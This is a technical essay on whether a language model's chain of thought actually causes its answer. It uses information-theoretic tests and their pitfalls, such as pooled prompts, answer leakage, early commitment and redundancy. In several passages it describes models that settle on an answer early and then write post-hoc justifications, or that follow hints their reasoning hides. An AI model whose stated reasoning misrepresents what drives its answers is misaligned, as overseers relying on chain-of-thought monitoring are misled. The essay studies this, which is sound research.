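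Tool output is easy to overlook because it arrives partway through a rollout. If the model uses a calculator and the log omits the result, the later reasoning and the answer may agree only because both depend on that number.

Providers often withhold a model's chain of thought and show a summary instead. By 2025, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all offered reasoning models that worked this way, while anyone running an open-weight model such as DeepSeek-R1 could read every token. Policies vary between models and change over time, so an analyst needs to check the documentation for the exact version.

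The answer depends on the hidden chain, and rewriting the summary would not change the answer. The text claim is therefore false of the summary, however well the summary predicts the answer. A summary can still provide evidence about the hidden chain. If the summarizer receives only the prompt and the chain, its summary is in effect a label for the chain, so positive information in the summary implies a causal link from the hidden chain to the answer. If the summarizer also receives the answer, it may produce a summary that matches the answer, and the test can't support that conclusion.

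**Unseen states.** Some experimental models pass vectors between reasoning steps, either alongside words or in place of them. The equality still holds if the weights and the visible text completely determine these vectors, because pasting in the text restores them. It fails when the hidden state depends on chance events that the text doesn't record, such as extra tokens that the software draws at random and never shows, because two rollouts with identical visible text can then be in different states.

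Selecting rollouts by their answers can cause a similar error with an ordinary transformer. Some systems generate several rollouts and return the one that a scoring model scores highest. If the scoring model gives higher scores to rollouts in which the chain and the answer agree, the chain and the answer will tend to agree in the returned rollouts, even if the chain had no effect on the answer.

Unless the software discards unlikely tokens, every possible chain has some probability, so the equality formally covers all of them. But an analyst who only observes rollouts will never see a chain with a probability of one in a billion billion. The table shows what this can hide by comparing the chain-following and hint-following models when the chain supports the hinted city in three quarters of rollouts, as before, and when it always does.

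| Quantity, in bits | Chain-following, ¾ | Hint-following, ¾ | Chain-following, always | Hint-following, always |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I(Z;Y), mutual information | 1 | 0.19 | 1 | 1 |
| I(Z;Y\|X), predictive information | 0.81 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Information flow with the prompt held fixed | 0.81 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Information flow with chains chosen regardless of the prompt | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

When the chain always supports the hint, predictive information is zero for both models. The flow with a fixed prompt is also zero, because each prompt has only one chain to force. Choosing chains regardless of the prompt distinguishes the models, but it requires pairings of prompt and chain that never occur naturally. Lizier and Prokopenko point out that an analyst who doesn't know a system's rules can calculate forced probabilities from observations only if all the relevant combinations occur. Jia and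 colleagues' warning that transcripts can't show whether a model uses its chain of thought therefore applies fully in this case, but it is too strong when the chains vary on a fixed prompt.

Janzing and colleagues distinguish factual influence, which depends on the values a cause normally takes, from potential influence, which also includes values that rarely or never occur. Predictive information measures factual influence. They also propose that the strength of a causal arrow should be at least the conditional mutual information between the cause and the target, given the target's other direct causes. If so, I(Z;Y|X) is a lower limit on how strongly the chain drives the answer.

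### Testing a single step

An analyst testing whether one step matters has to decide what to hold fixed. In an invented example, a model takes three steps to decide whether 391 is prime. In step 1 it tries dividing by 17, and half the time it wrongly finds a remainder. Step 2 is a passing remark about whether 391 looks prime, and step 3 states a conclusion. Steps 2 and 3 each agree with step 1 in 90% of rollouts, independently of each other. The answer always repeats step 3, so the remark in step 2 has no effect on the answer.

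| Information about the answer, in bits | Holding only the prompt fixed | Holding the prompt and earlier steps fixed | Holding the prompt and all other steps fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1, the division | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0 |
| Step 2, the remark | 0.32 | 0 | 0 |
| Step 3, the conclusion | 1 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Sum | 1.85 | 1 | 0.47 |

When only the prompt is fixed, the remark appears to contribute 0.32 bits because the division influences both the remark and, through the conclusion, the answer. Earlier steps confound later ones just as the prompt confounds the whole chain.

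Holding the earlier steps fixed as well removes this confounding. The direct causes of a step are the prompt and the steps before it, and Raginsky explains that controlling for all the direct causes of a variable is enough to calculate the effect of forcing it. The result is the step's total effect, including any influence through later steps. These are the values that add up to the predictive information of the whole chain:

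I(Z;Y|X) = Σ_j I(Z_j; Y | X, Z_1, …, Z_{j−1})

If the analyst holds all the other steps fixed, the test can detect only a step's direct effect on the answer. Lizier and Prokopenko write that isolating a direct effect requires fixing at least the target's other direct causes. A transformer can draw on any earlier token when it answers, so every other step could be a direct cause. The division now scores zero, although it largely determines the answer, because it affects the answer only through the conclusion. The limit that Li and colleagues derive from step entropy also holds every other step fixed, so a step that looks unimportant by that measure may still have shaped later steps.

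Conditional mutual information can underestimate even direct effects. If a later step repeats an earlier one word for word, the earlier step adds no information once the analyst knows the later one, even if the model takes its answer from the earlier step. Ay and Polani illustrate this with two variables that copy the same random bit and a third that copies one of them. With the other copy held fixed, the conditional mutual information is 0, but the information flow is 1 bit. If the third variable is instead set by a coin toss whenever the copies disagree, the flow is only 0.31 bits. Observation alone cannot distinguish the two systems, because the copies never disagree unless someone intervenes.

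*Direct and Indirect Effects* (2019) points out that information flow can't measure what Pearl calls natural direct effects, because it sets the other variables to chosen values. For the division, a natural direct effect would be the result of changing step 1 while keeping the later steps as they would have been without the change.

For most purposes the total effect is the one to measure. The analyst must hold the full text of the earlier steps fixed, not just their labels, because anything the labels miss can still confound the result. The simplest way is to stop a rollout just before the step in question and let the model continue from there a few hundred times. Every continuation then has the same prompt and earlier text, so the analyst can test the next step the same way as a whole chain. The result applies only to that partial chain, so a general claim requires testing many partial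 chains.

### Granger's definition and Pearl's objection

In *Forget BIT, It is All about TOKEN*, Bai argues that a language model satisfies Granger's definition at every step of generation, provided the prompt is informative about the next token. Bai compares a full predictor, which has the knowledge stored in the weights, the prompt and the text generated so far, with a reduced predictor, which has only the knowledge in the weights.

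This comparison removes the prompt and the chain of thought together, so it can't show which of them mattered. The hint-following model would meet the definition when it gives its answer, even though its chain of thought has no effect, because the colleague's remark in the prompt predicts the answer. A test of the reasoning has to include the prompt in both predictors.

Bai also reports Pearl's objection that Granger causality is only correlation with an order in time. Pearl's ladder of causation has three rungs: association (what can we infer about Y from observing Z?), intervention (what happens to Y if someone sets Z?) and counterfactuals (what would Y have been in this case if Z had been different?). Answering a question on a higher rung with observations from a lower one requires causal assumptions from outside the data. Bai concludes that models trained only to predict text can't achieve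 genuine causal reasoning on their own.

That conclusion is about how well a model can reason about the world. Whether its chain of thought causes its answer is a separate question, and the outside assumptions needed to answer it are available. Pearl is right that conditional mutual information is only an association, since a system with hidden common causes could produce the same value. But for an ordinary transformer with a complete record of its text, we can treat the association as the result of an intervention because we know how the software works. This result doesn't reach Pearl's counterfactual rung, because the effect of a chain on the probabilities doesn't show whether one particular answer would have been different.

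### Evidence about text, and about reasons

When these conditions hold and predictive information is positive, the model writes at least two chains for the same prompt that lead to different answer probabilities. Replacing one chain with the other would change those probabilities, so the text claim is true. Zero predictive information doesn't refute the claim, because text the model doesn't normally write might still change the answer.

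Predictive information, however large, can never establish the reasons claim by itself. Suppose the analyst encrypts every chain in the data, so that each distinct chain becomes a different meaningless string. The predictive information stays the same, because it depends only on which chains go with which answers. It therefore can't show that the meaning of the words affected the answer. In the question about Rome and New York, the predictive information could be the same whether the point about winters influenced the answer or the model copied the letter from the last line of its reasoning.

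Labelling the chains by their reasoning doesn't isolate the effect of that reasoning. Chains that use method A on 391 might also be longer or more firmly worded. If the label predicts the answer, something in the text affects the answer, but it might be the length or the tone. To test the method alone, an experimenter would need chains that differ only in method, and a model may never produce such a pair without intervention.

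## How the tests report influence that is not there

Predictive information measures causal influence only when the analyst holds the complete prompt fixed. To measure the influence of a single reasoning step, the analyst must also hold fixed all the text before that step. Stored transcripts often contain just one rollout per prompt, and analysts who work around this limitation can get a strong positive result from a chain of thought that had no effect on the answer.

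### Pooled prompts

Suppose a data set contains two prompts in equal numbers. On the first, the model always writes in style A (numbered steps) and answers yes. On the second, it always writes in style B (flowing paragraphs) and answers no. When the prompts are pooled, the answer can be predicted from the style, so the information between them is 1 bit, the most that a yes-or-no answer allows. Within each prompt the information is 0, because neither the style nor the answer varies. If an experimenter forces style B on the first prompt, the model still answers yes.

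*Modes of Information Flow* (James, Masante Ayala and colleagues, 2018) calls this kind of dependence shared flow. It can arise when two series respond to a common driver, which here is the prompt.

Controlling for the topic of the prompt removes only part of the problem. Suppose four prompts are about divisibility and four are about geography. Three of the divisibility prompts produce style A and a yes, and the fourth produces style B and a no. One of the geography prompts produces style A and a yes, and the other three produce style B and a no. Across all eight prompts, the style again gives 1 bit of information about the answer. An analyst who knows the topic starts with 0.81 bits of uncertainty about the answer, and the style removes all of it. Controlling for topic therefore lowers the apparent influence from 1 bit to 0.81 bits, when the correct value is 0.

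The same limit applies to any summary of the prompt, C. If the chain has no effect on the answer, it adds nothing once the full prompt is known, and

I(Z;Y|C) ≤ I(X;Y|C)

The false signal can be as large as the information about the answer that is in the prompt but not in the summary. An embedding is a finer summary than a topic, but "Is 391 prime?" and "Is 397 prime?" probably have similar embeddings and have opposite answers. A predictor that treats similar embeddings alike will predict the same yes rate for both questions, so some of the false signal remains. To remove it reliably, the test has to control for the prompt itself.

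Some links hold up when tested by experiment. *Beyond the Opening* (2026) found that the average length of chains of thought for GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, varied with the first word, usually "Okay", "Alright", "To" or "First". The difference persisted when the experimenters forced each of the four openings on every question, which rules out the explanation that harder questions led to both a particular opening and a longer chain. The first word therefore does affect the length of the reasoning, but this result doesn't show whether it affects the answer.

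An unrecorded hint can produce a false positive even when every logged prompt is identical. Suppose a hidden instruction tells the model to say yes in half of 200 rollouts and no in the other half, and the model writes in style A for the first group and style B for the second. Forcing the model to write in the other style would not change its answer. But the analyst believes the prompt is fixed, and the estimated information between style and answer is 1 bit. The test statistic is 277, against a threshold of 3.84. A permutation test also gives a false positive, because it shuffles answers between the two groups as if they were one.

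An analyst with access to the model's probabilities can catch this error by feeding the logged text back into the model. Without the hidden instruction, the model might give yes a probability of 0.5 after either style, even though every logged rollout in style A ended in yes. The analyst can tell from this mismatch that something is missing from the log. Information calculated from these probabilities would be 0, which is correct, because scoring a chain under the logged prompt amounts to forcing that chain into a rollout without the hidden instruction.

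### An answer chosen early

Holding the prompt fixed keeps a test of the whole chain from reporting false influence, but a test of one sentence within the chain can still report it. Suppose the first sentence picks yes or no at random, with equal chances. A later sentence elaborates on that choice, and the answer depends only on the first sentence. The later sentence predicts the answer perfectly, so it carries 1 bit of information about the answer, but it carries 0 bits once the analyst holds the first sentence fixed. Replacing the later sentence with one that supports the opposite answer would not change the model's answer.

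The chain as a whole also carries 1 bit, and that result is correct, because changing the first sentence changes the answer. But it would be wrong to infer that the elaboration contributed, because everything after the first sentence is a post-hoc explanation of the answer. Anwar and colleagues note that predictive information can be positive even when a chain is only such an explanation.

Conditioning on the first sentence gives the right result here, but it would give the same result for a model whose answer depended only on the later sentence. As long as the two sentences always agree, both models have 1 bit before conditioning and 0 after it. Williams and Beer (2011), in *Generalized Measures of Information Transfer*, make the general point that if two sources are perfectly synchronized, nobody can tell from observation alone which drives the target. But if the later sentence contradicted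 the first in one rollout out of ten, conditioning would leave 0 bits for the first model and 0.47 for the second.

Findings differ on how often real models commit early. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, measured the answer's probability after each step in several families of reasoning models. The models typically switched abruptly from temporary guesses to a stable, confident answer, often in a single step and well before the reasoning ended. Stopping at that point shortened the reasoning by up to 55% with a negligible effect on performance. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) found that models wrote about as much after a first step that was enough to reach the correct answer as after a first step that was wrong.

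By contrast, *The Last Word Often Wins* (Garcia, 2026) found early commitment in fewer than 5% of cases. The studies used different models, tasks and definitions, so their rates aren't comparable. They still show that an analyst can't assume a late step mattered just because it predicts the answer.

### Running answers and the reverse direction

If the experimenter asks for an answer after every step, the analyst can also test whether these answers predict later reasoning. A positive result looks like rationalization, in which the model settles on an answer and then writes reasons to justify it.

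Suppose the model is again looking for a divisor of 391. In step 1 it divides by 17, and half the time it wrongly finds a remainder. The experimenter collects the running answer on a copy of the text, and it is yes after a correct division and no after a wrong one. In the original rollout, the model goes on to write in step 2 that 391 has a divisor or that it is prime, in line with step 1. If the analyst has labelled step 1 only as "divides by 17", the running answer carries 1 bit of information about step 2. But the model never saw that answer when it wrote step 2, so changing it from yes to no on the copy would leave step 2 the same.

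The reply and step 2 agree because both depend on the full text of step 1. Once that text is fixed, the software draws them separately:

p(y_1, z_2 | x, z_1) = p(y_1 | x, z_1) p(z_2 | x, z_1)

Here y_1 is the running answer after step 1, and z_2 is step 2. The reply that gives y_1 is not left in the original text, so it cannot influence step 2. With the earlier text fully controlled for, the information between y_1 and z_2 is zero for every model, including one that rationalizes. The reverse test therefore gives either zero or a positive result caused by incomplete control of the earlier text, and neither is evidence about rationalization. Leaving the reply in the text would let it influence step 2, but the experiment would then have created the effect it was meant to detect.

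Tracking how the running answer changes is more informative. *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026) did this for medical multiple-choice questions, before and after distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's output. At up to ten points in each chain, the experimenters added "The answer is (" and recorded the probability the model assigned to each of the four options. If the model chose an option first and then justified it, the final choice should be likely from the start of the chain to the end.

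| Measure | Before distillation | After distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the final choice before any reasoning | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| Average step at which the choice became fixed | 1.35 | 1.69 |
| Lowest probability of the final choice during the reasoning | 0.69 | 0.49 |

The paper concludes that the distilled model was not just choosing an option and then adding reasons for it. The figures show less early commitment after distillation, but much remains. Before any reasoning, the distilled model gave its final choice a probability of 0.64, against 0.25 for a random guess, and on average the choice became fixed before the second step. Early stability doesn't prove rationalization, since a model may know the answer to an easy question without reasoning through it.

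A running answer can also stop changing for a while and then change again as the reasoning continues. *CALM* (2026) asked a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model for trial answers on competition mathematics. When two consecutive trial answers first agreed, they were right 46.0% of the time, but letting the model complete its reasoning raised accuracy to 56.4%. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) counts the tokens a model writes after its decision, but the count depends on how the experimenter determines when the model decided. Evidence that a choice precedes the text has to come from inside the network. In *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026), for example, probes sometimes decoded a decision to use a tool before the model had written any reasoning.

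### A bit that belongs to two sources

Running answers also allow a test in the usual direction, from each step to the next answer. Suppose each step checks the work so far and finds a mistake half the time. If it finds one, the running yes-or-no answer flips; otherwise it stays the same. The new answer is therefore yes if the previous answer was yes or the step found a mistake, but not both, a rule called exclusive-or.

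James, Barnett and Crutchfield use the same rule for two abstract series in *Information Flows?*. If the previous answer is equally likely to be yes or no, the new answer has 1 bit of uncertainty. Knowing the previous answer alone removes none of that uncertainty, but also knowing the reasoning step removes all of it, so the transfer entropy from the reasoning to the answer is 1 bit.

The calculation can also start with the step. The step alone removes none of the uncertainty, because finding a mistake is as likely to lead to a yes as a no. Adding the previous answer then removes the whole bit. The same bit is therefore assigned to the step in the first calculation and to the previous answer in the second, although it comes from the two together. The authors conclude that transfer entropy is wrong to attribute it to one source.

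The step does affect the answer, which flips every time an experimenter sets the step to "I made a mistake." But it is wrong to conclude that the step conveyed the answer, because someone who saw only those words couldn't tell whether the model was about to say yes or no.

I(Z;Y|W) measures the information Z provides about Y when a third variable, W, is already known, including any that Z provides only in combination with W. James, Barnett and Crutchfield trace the error to the belief that conditioning subtracts W's influence and leaves only what Z and Y share without it. If it did, conditioning could never increase the information between Z and Y, but in the exclusive-or example that information rises from 0 to 1 bit.

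Partial information decomposition separates the parts. Two sources, Z and W, can provide information about Y in three ways:

- Unique information comes from one source and is not available from the other.
- Redundant information is available from either source.
- Synergistic information is available only from both together.

Mutual information, I(Z;Y), is the unique information from Z plus the redundant information. Conditioning on W removes the redundant part and adds the synergistic part, which gives the conditional mutual information, I(Z;Y|W).

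| How Y is produced, in bits | I(Z;Y) | I(Z;Y\|W) | Kind of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y copies Z, and W is unrelated to both | 1 | 1 | Unique to Z |
| Y copies W, and Z always matches W | 1 | 0 | Redundant |
| Y is the exclusive-or of Z and W | 0 | 1 | Synergistic |

Conditioning removes the false positives from pooled prompts and early choices, which belong in the second row. In the third row, conditioning itself produces the misleading figure.

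Most cases are mixtures. *Can Transfer Entropy Infer Information Flow in Neuronal Circuits for Cognitive Processing?* (Tehrani-Saleh and Adami, 2019) works through all 16 rules that turn two yes-or-no inputs into one output. Under an "and" rule, the new answer would be yes only if the previous answer was yes and the current step approved it. The transfer entropy from the step is 0.5 bits, while the previous answer is credited with only 0.31 bits, although the rule treats the two inputs identically. The difference of 0.19 bits is synergy, which the calculation assigns to whichever source the analyst adds last.

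The same thing can happen with real recordings. Williams and Beer reanalysed Schreiber's data from a sleeping patient with apnoea and found that the unique transfer between heart rate and breathing was consistent with zero in both directions. The transfer entropy Schreiber had measured came from synergy. The heart's apparent influence on the next breath depended on the patient's chest volume and was strongest when that volume was low.

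In 2016, no method of measuring unique information was broadly accepted. James and colleagues later proposed one based on cryptography. It measures how much secret information the source and the target could agree on if an eavesdropper knew the past of everything else. They estimate an upper limit on this amount by blurring or discarding the eavesdropper's data and taking the lowest conditional mutual information that results. In the exclusive-or example, discarding the previous answer gives 0, so the step has no unique information.

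This problem matters when an analyst divides credit between the prompt and the chain, or between steps, because synergistic information has no correct division. It doesn't affect the text claim, for which a positive I(Z;Y|X) still leads to the right conclusion. Reporting I(Z;Y) as well helps, because if I(Z;Y|X) is higher, the synergy must be at least as large as the difference.

### Chains that state the answer

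Answer leakage, such as a final line that reads "so the answer is B", usually gives a chain of thought a high score on any predictive measure. Unlike a high score from pooled prompts, this one can reflect real influence, because the final line can strongly affect the answer. But it doesn't show that the reasons before that line did. *State over Tokens* (2025) likewise argues that reasoning tokens are an important part of the process that produces the answer but not a faithful explanation of it.

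Two hypothetical models answer the same question with A or B. In both, the reasons favour A in half the rollouts and B in the other half. The last line of the reasoning names a letter, and the model gives that letter as its answer. The reason-led model names the letter its reasons favour, while the line-led model names one at random.

| Test | Reason-led model | Line-led model |
|---|---|---|
| Information in the whole chain | 1 bit | 1 bit |
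| Information in the reasons, with the last line removed | 1 bit | 0 |
| Information in the reasons, with the stated letter held fixed | 0 | 0 |
| Force the last line to name the other letter | Answer changes | Answer changes |
| Reverse the reasons and let the model write the last line | Answer changes | No effect |

The whole-chain score can't distinguish the two models, but removing the last line can. Conditioning on the letter gives zero for both models because the reasons affect the answer only through that letter.

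The inflation can be large. *RORA* found an average of 0.121 nats of ordinary conditional information in human-written rationales for true-or-false questions. The average rose to 0.673 when the researchers added a sentence such as "The answer is True". That sentence alone also scored 0.673, close to the maximum of 0.693 for a question with two equally likely answers. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (2020) estimated that human explanations also gave away the answer, about 85% of the time in one data set and 97% in another.

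#### Removing the final statement

Garcia used GSM8K's worked solutions to test the effect of the final line, which states the answer. Introducing errors into the last third of each solution lowered the accuracy of Qwen 2.5-3B, a small open model, by 76 percentage points. After Garcia removed only the final line, the same kind of corruption lowered accuracy by 4 points. Without this comparison, an analyst would have concluded that the model's answer depended mostly on the last steps of the calculation.

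In another test, the model was right 95% of the time when the reasoning was wrong but the final line was correct. With correct reasoning and a wrong final line, it was right only 40% of the time. The effect was much weaker in larger models, and Qwen 2.5-32B followed a wrong final line in only 1% of cases.

Removing the line itself changes some answers if the model then has to answer from the edited text. When Garcia replaced it with "Therefore. Let me verify this computation.", Qwen 2.5-7B reversed the sign of 94 out of 100 answers. A more neutral sentence avoided the sign reversals, but accuracy before any corruption was still only 27%, compared with 61% for the original solutions.

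An analyst who uses labels or a separately trained predictor can avoid this disturbance by deleting the line from the data after the rollouts are complete, which doesn't affect the model's behaviour. But the answer may also appear earlier in the chain. On BigMath mathematics problems, Anwar and colleagues found the complete output in the chain in 76% of rollouts from the model they had rewarded for informative reasoning, and in 84% from a model trained with an accurate grader.

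#### Masking the answer wherever it appears

Masking deals with these earlier mentions. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains*, hid every occurrence of the correct answer in chains that GPT-OSS-120B had written for problems from a mathematics competition. The model's accuracy when answering from the chain fell from 91.3% to 73.3%. It could often work out the answer from what remained. For example, one chain states that "the required sum is 21+49 = 70", and with the 70 hidden, the model can still add 21 and 49.

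The same study inserted the sentence "Thus answer: 123." up to three times as often as the true answer appeared, and accuracy remained at 91.3%. This contrasts with Garcia's results for small models, but the tests differ in more than model size. The inserted answer was the same arbitrary number for every problem, while Garcia's wrong answers were plausible and came at the end of the solution.

A Granger-style test would need to mask the answer the model gave, whether or not it was correct. Masking can remove too much, since the number 5 may be both the answer and a quantity in the calculation. It can also leave clues. *RORA* points out that in English the grammar around a masked word may reveal that it was a negation, and in pilot experiments the predictors learned to use such patterns.

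*RORA* therefore replaces the revealing words instead of masking them. It trains a small model to predict the answer from the rationale alone, identifies the words that this model relies on, and generates versions of the text with those words altered to fit each possible answer. It then trains the final predictor on all the versions, which discourages the predictor from using the altered words. Adding "The answer is True" then raised the average score only from 0.115 to 0.119. The method requires training several extra models.

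#### Conditioning on the leak

Conditioning on whether an explanation leaks the answer leaves the text intact. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* sorts explanations into those that reveal the answer and those that don't, measures how much the explanation helps in each group and averages the two results. If every explanation leaks, the second group is empty and the score is undefined, which happened when *RORA* applied the method to rationales with the answer added. *Evaluating Explanations* (2020) also raises doubts about whether averaging the groups solves the problem, especially when trivial explanations leak the answer.

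*REV* conditions on an empty restatement of the question and answer, but leakage still raised the score in *RORA*'s tests. The bare statement of the answer scored 0.147, higher than the human-written rationales at −0.038.

Conditioning on the stated answer creates a more basic problem for a chain of thought. In the reason-led model, the stated letter is a mediator, so holding it fixed gives a result of zero, and the analyst would dismiss reasoning that had determined the outcome.

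If only transcripts are available, the best first step is to delete every statement of the answer and report the information estimate with and without those statements. Anwar and colleagues similarly removed text that the chain had copied from the output. They then recalculated the length of the chains and the monitor's accuracy, but not the information estimate. The accuracy changed by at most 1.5 percentage points, so copying doesn't explain why the monitor succeeded, but it may still account for part of the information estimate.

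## How the tests miss influence that is there

Predictive information measures only the influence that shows up as differences between rollouts of the same prompt. A chain of thought can control the answer completely without producing any such differences. An analyst who fixes the prompt, controls for earlier text and deletes every statement of the answer may therefore get an estimate of zero even when the model would have answered differently had the chain of thought said something else.

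### The ceiling set by the answer

A chain of thought can't remove more uncertainty than there is:

I(Z;Y|X) ≤ H(Y|X)

If the answer to a yes/no question is the same in 95% of rollouts, its entropy is −(0.95 log₂ 0.95 + 0.05 log₂ 0.05), or 0.286 bits, and the predictive information can't exceed that. The limit is 0.081 bits at 99% and 0 if the answer never varies.

Suppose a model always gives the answer its chain of thought supports, and the chain goes wrong in 5% of rollouts. The chain determines every answer, but the predictive information is only 0.286 bits. Dividing by the ceiling gives a fairer measure, which is 100% here and about 8% for the choice of method in the 391 example. If the ceiling is zero, the ratio is zero divided by zero. It should be undefined in that case, because the rollouts contain no evidence either way.

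A low ceiling also weakens the significance test. Suppose 200 rollouts divide evenly between methods A and B, and every "no" answer comes after method B. With five "no" answers, about 6% of random shuffles would put all five after the same method, so a permutation test at the 5% level would need at least six to detect the link.

Anwar and colleagues found that the information estimate for a small reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 was almost two orders of magnitude lower than for their other models on the MBPP programming tasks. The estimate alone can't show whether this model relied less on its reasoning or wrote more uniform programs.

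### One prompt, one chain

The predictive information also can't exceed H(Z|X), the uncertainty in the chain of thought given the prompt. Deterministic decoding always picks the most probable token, so each prompt leads to exactly one chain. H(Z|X) is then 0, and so is the predictive information, however much the chain influences the answer.

Using the model's own probabilities doesn't help. If the model gives yes a probability of 0.7 after its only chain, the average over 16 identical chains is also 0.7, and the estimate is ln(0.7/0.7) = 0. Adding prompts doesn't help either, since each new prompt also has only one chain. The analyst might find a link between chains and answers across prompts, but the prompts themselves could have produced it.

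### A sum worked out on the page

Suppose a model adds 347 and 586 column by column in its chain of thought and gets 933 in every rollout. Without the chain of thought, it is right only one time in four. If an experimenter removes the second carry, the written total becomes 833 and the model gives that as its answer. The chain of thought drives the answer, but the predictive information is 0 because the answer is the same in every unedited rollout.

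This case conflicts with a remark by Anwar and colleagues that positive predictive information is "implied by CoT [chain of thought] being necessary for solving the task". They prove the propositions around this remark but not the remark itself, and their experiments measure necessity by how much accuracy falls without a chain of thought. On 100 hard BigMath problems, writing a chain of thought raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 5% to 7% on the first attempt, and from 16% to 34% within four attempts. On MBPP, first-attempt accuracy rose only from 68.4% to 69.4%. A chain of thought raises accuracy on the sum from 25% to 100%, a far larger gain than on either task, so by this standard the sum is a counterexample.

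The remark would be true if "necessary" meant that the chains a model actually writes lead to different answers, but then it would only restate the definition of positive information. It is probably a good guide on hard problems, where reasoning often fails and answers vary, but it does not hold where reasoning works reliably.

Their theorem about monitors still holds for the ideal monitor it describes, which has access to the model's answer probabilities for every prompt. That monitor already predicts 933, so it gains no information from the chain of thought. A real monitor that is bad at arithmetic would gain a lot. Anwar and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis leaves out such computational advantages, and point out that doing a calculation can increase the information a limited reader can use.

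### Series that copy each other

The same problem arises with ordinary time series. Janzing and colleagues discuss an example from Ay and Polani that matches the chain of coin tosses with both copying probabilities at 1. Each series always copies the other, so Y's own past predicts it perfectly. The transfer entropy and directed information from Z are both 0, even though changing Z_{t−1} would change Y_t. *Measuring Sample Path Causal Influences with Relative Entropy* (Schamberg and Coleman, 2018) describes the general problem as a series whose own past predicts it well but does not cause it.

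Janzing and colleagues concede that the example is "somewhat unfair", because no amount of observation could distinguish these series from two that never interact. They therefore add a small probability ε that each copy is wrong. If h(p) is the entropy of a yes/no variable that is yes with probability p, the transfer entropy is then h(2ε(1−ε)) − h(ε), and their own measure of causal strength is 1 − h(ε).

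| Copying errors | Transfer entropy, in bits | Causal strength, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| 10% | 0.21 | 0.53 |
| 1% | 0.06 | 0.92 |
| 0.1% | 0.01 | 0.99 |

As the copying becomes more reliable, Z has more control over Y, but the transfer entropy falls towards zero.

A test on running answers can fail in the same way. A step that only repeats the running answer has a transfer entropy of 0. But if the model reads its final answer from that step, changing "so the answer is yes" to "so the answer is no" would make it answer no.

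### Too much history

Lizier and Prokopenko measured the difference between prediction and influence in a cellular automaton, a row of cells that are each on or off and all update together. Under rule 54, a cell switches if at least one of its two neighbours is on, and otherwise stays the same. Changing the left neighbour therefore changes the cell's next state whenever the right neighbour is off. Most of the row settles into a repeating background, and small moving patterns called gliders cross it.

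The table gives the results for the influence of a cell's left neighbour.

| Measure | What it asks | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Apparent transfer entropy | How much does the neighbour help predict the cell, given the cell's last 16 states? | 0.080 |
| Complete transfer entropy | How much does it help, given those 16 states and the right neighbour? | 0.193 |
| Complete transfer entropy, short history | How much does it help, given only the cell's last state and the right neighbour? | 0.521 |
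| Information flow | How much does setting the neighbour affect the cell, with the cell's last state and the right neighbour also set? | 0.523 |

In the repeating background of a cellular automaton, a cell's last 16 states show where it is in the cycle, so its neighbour's state adds almost nothing to a prediction of its next state. Transfer entropy is high mainly at the gliders, which can't be predicted from a cell's own past. Information flow is about as high in the background as at the gliders, because the same rule operates everywhere and changing a neighbour would change the cell in either place. Lizier and Prokopenko call both results correct, because the two quantities measure different things. It is a mistake to read transfer entropy as a measure of causal effect.

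Shortening the history to one step raises the complete transfer entropy almost to the information flow. The other 15 states have no direct effect on the cell, but including them hides the neighbour's influence. Lizier and Prokopenko therefore advise including only the past states that directly affect the target when approximating causal effect.

This advice doesn't help with a transformer, because all the earlier text can directly affect what comes next. A reasoning step that is predictable from that text will then score close to zero, even if the answer depends on it.

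### Repeated results and later text

Redundancy can hide influence in experiments as well as in observational tests. Suppose a chain of thought states an intermediate result three times and the answer follows the majority. Each statement scores 0 when the analyst holds the others fixed.

Janzing and colleagues describe the same structure in an error-correcting code, in which a sender transmits three copies of one bit and the receiver takes the majority. Corrupting a single copy has no effect, but replacing all three with random bits destroys the information. An experimenter who edits one statement at a time would likewise see no change in the answer and might conclude that the result didn't matter. To find its influence, the experimenter has to edit the statements together.

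Holding later text fixed hides influence that passes through it, as with the division in the earlier three-step example. This mistake is easy to make when the later variable looks like a harmless control. In the 391 example, an analyst who worries that the chain's length matters might include it in both the full and reduced models. But if method A always takes more than 300 words and method B always takes fewer, the method doesn't vary within either length group. The estimated information then falls from 0.051 nats to 0, even though the choice of method still changes the chance of a yes.

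### Janzing's measure of causal strength

Janzing and colleagues wanted a measure that would not disappear when two causes move together. They proposed five postulates for the strength of an arrow in a causal graph, given here for the arrow from Z to Y:

- If a set of arrows has zero strength, the graph without them must still be consistent with the independence relations among the variables.
- If Z is Y's only cause and nothing confounds the two, the strength equals I(Z;Y).
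- The strength depends only on how Y responds to its direct causes and how often each combination of those causes occurs.
- The strength is at least I(Z;Y|X), where X stands for all of Y's other direct causes.
- If a set of arrows has zero strength, so does every arrow in it.

The second and third postulates together give the perfectly copying series a strength of 1 bit, which rules out transfer entropy as a measure of strength.

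Their own measure treats the arrow as a wire and asks what would happen if someone cut it. The loose end still needs an input, so they feed it values of Z drawn at random, without regard to X. For a language model, this means pasting in chains of thought from the whole collection of prompts, each as often as it occurs there:

p_cut(y|x) = Σ_z p(z) p(y|x,z)

The causal strength is the average KL divergence between the answer's probabilities with the wire intact, p(y|x,z), and with the wire cut, p_cut(y|x). Janzing and colleagues prove that it splits into two parts:

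causal strength = I(Z;Y|X) + Σ_x p(x) D( p(·|x) ‖ p_cut(·|x) )

The identity has the same form as the one for the no-chain baseline, with random chains in place of no chain. Its second term is the influence that predictive information misses. The table applies the identity to the earlier examples and to a set of eight equally common sums with different totals. The model always works out these sums correctly and reads the totals from the written chain.

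| Case, in bits | Predictive information | Second term | Causal strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-following model, chain supports the hint ¾ of the time | 0.81 | 0.19 | 1 |
| Chain-following model, chain always supports the hint | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Hint-following model, either case | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Eight sums worked out on the page | 0 | 3 | 3 |

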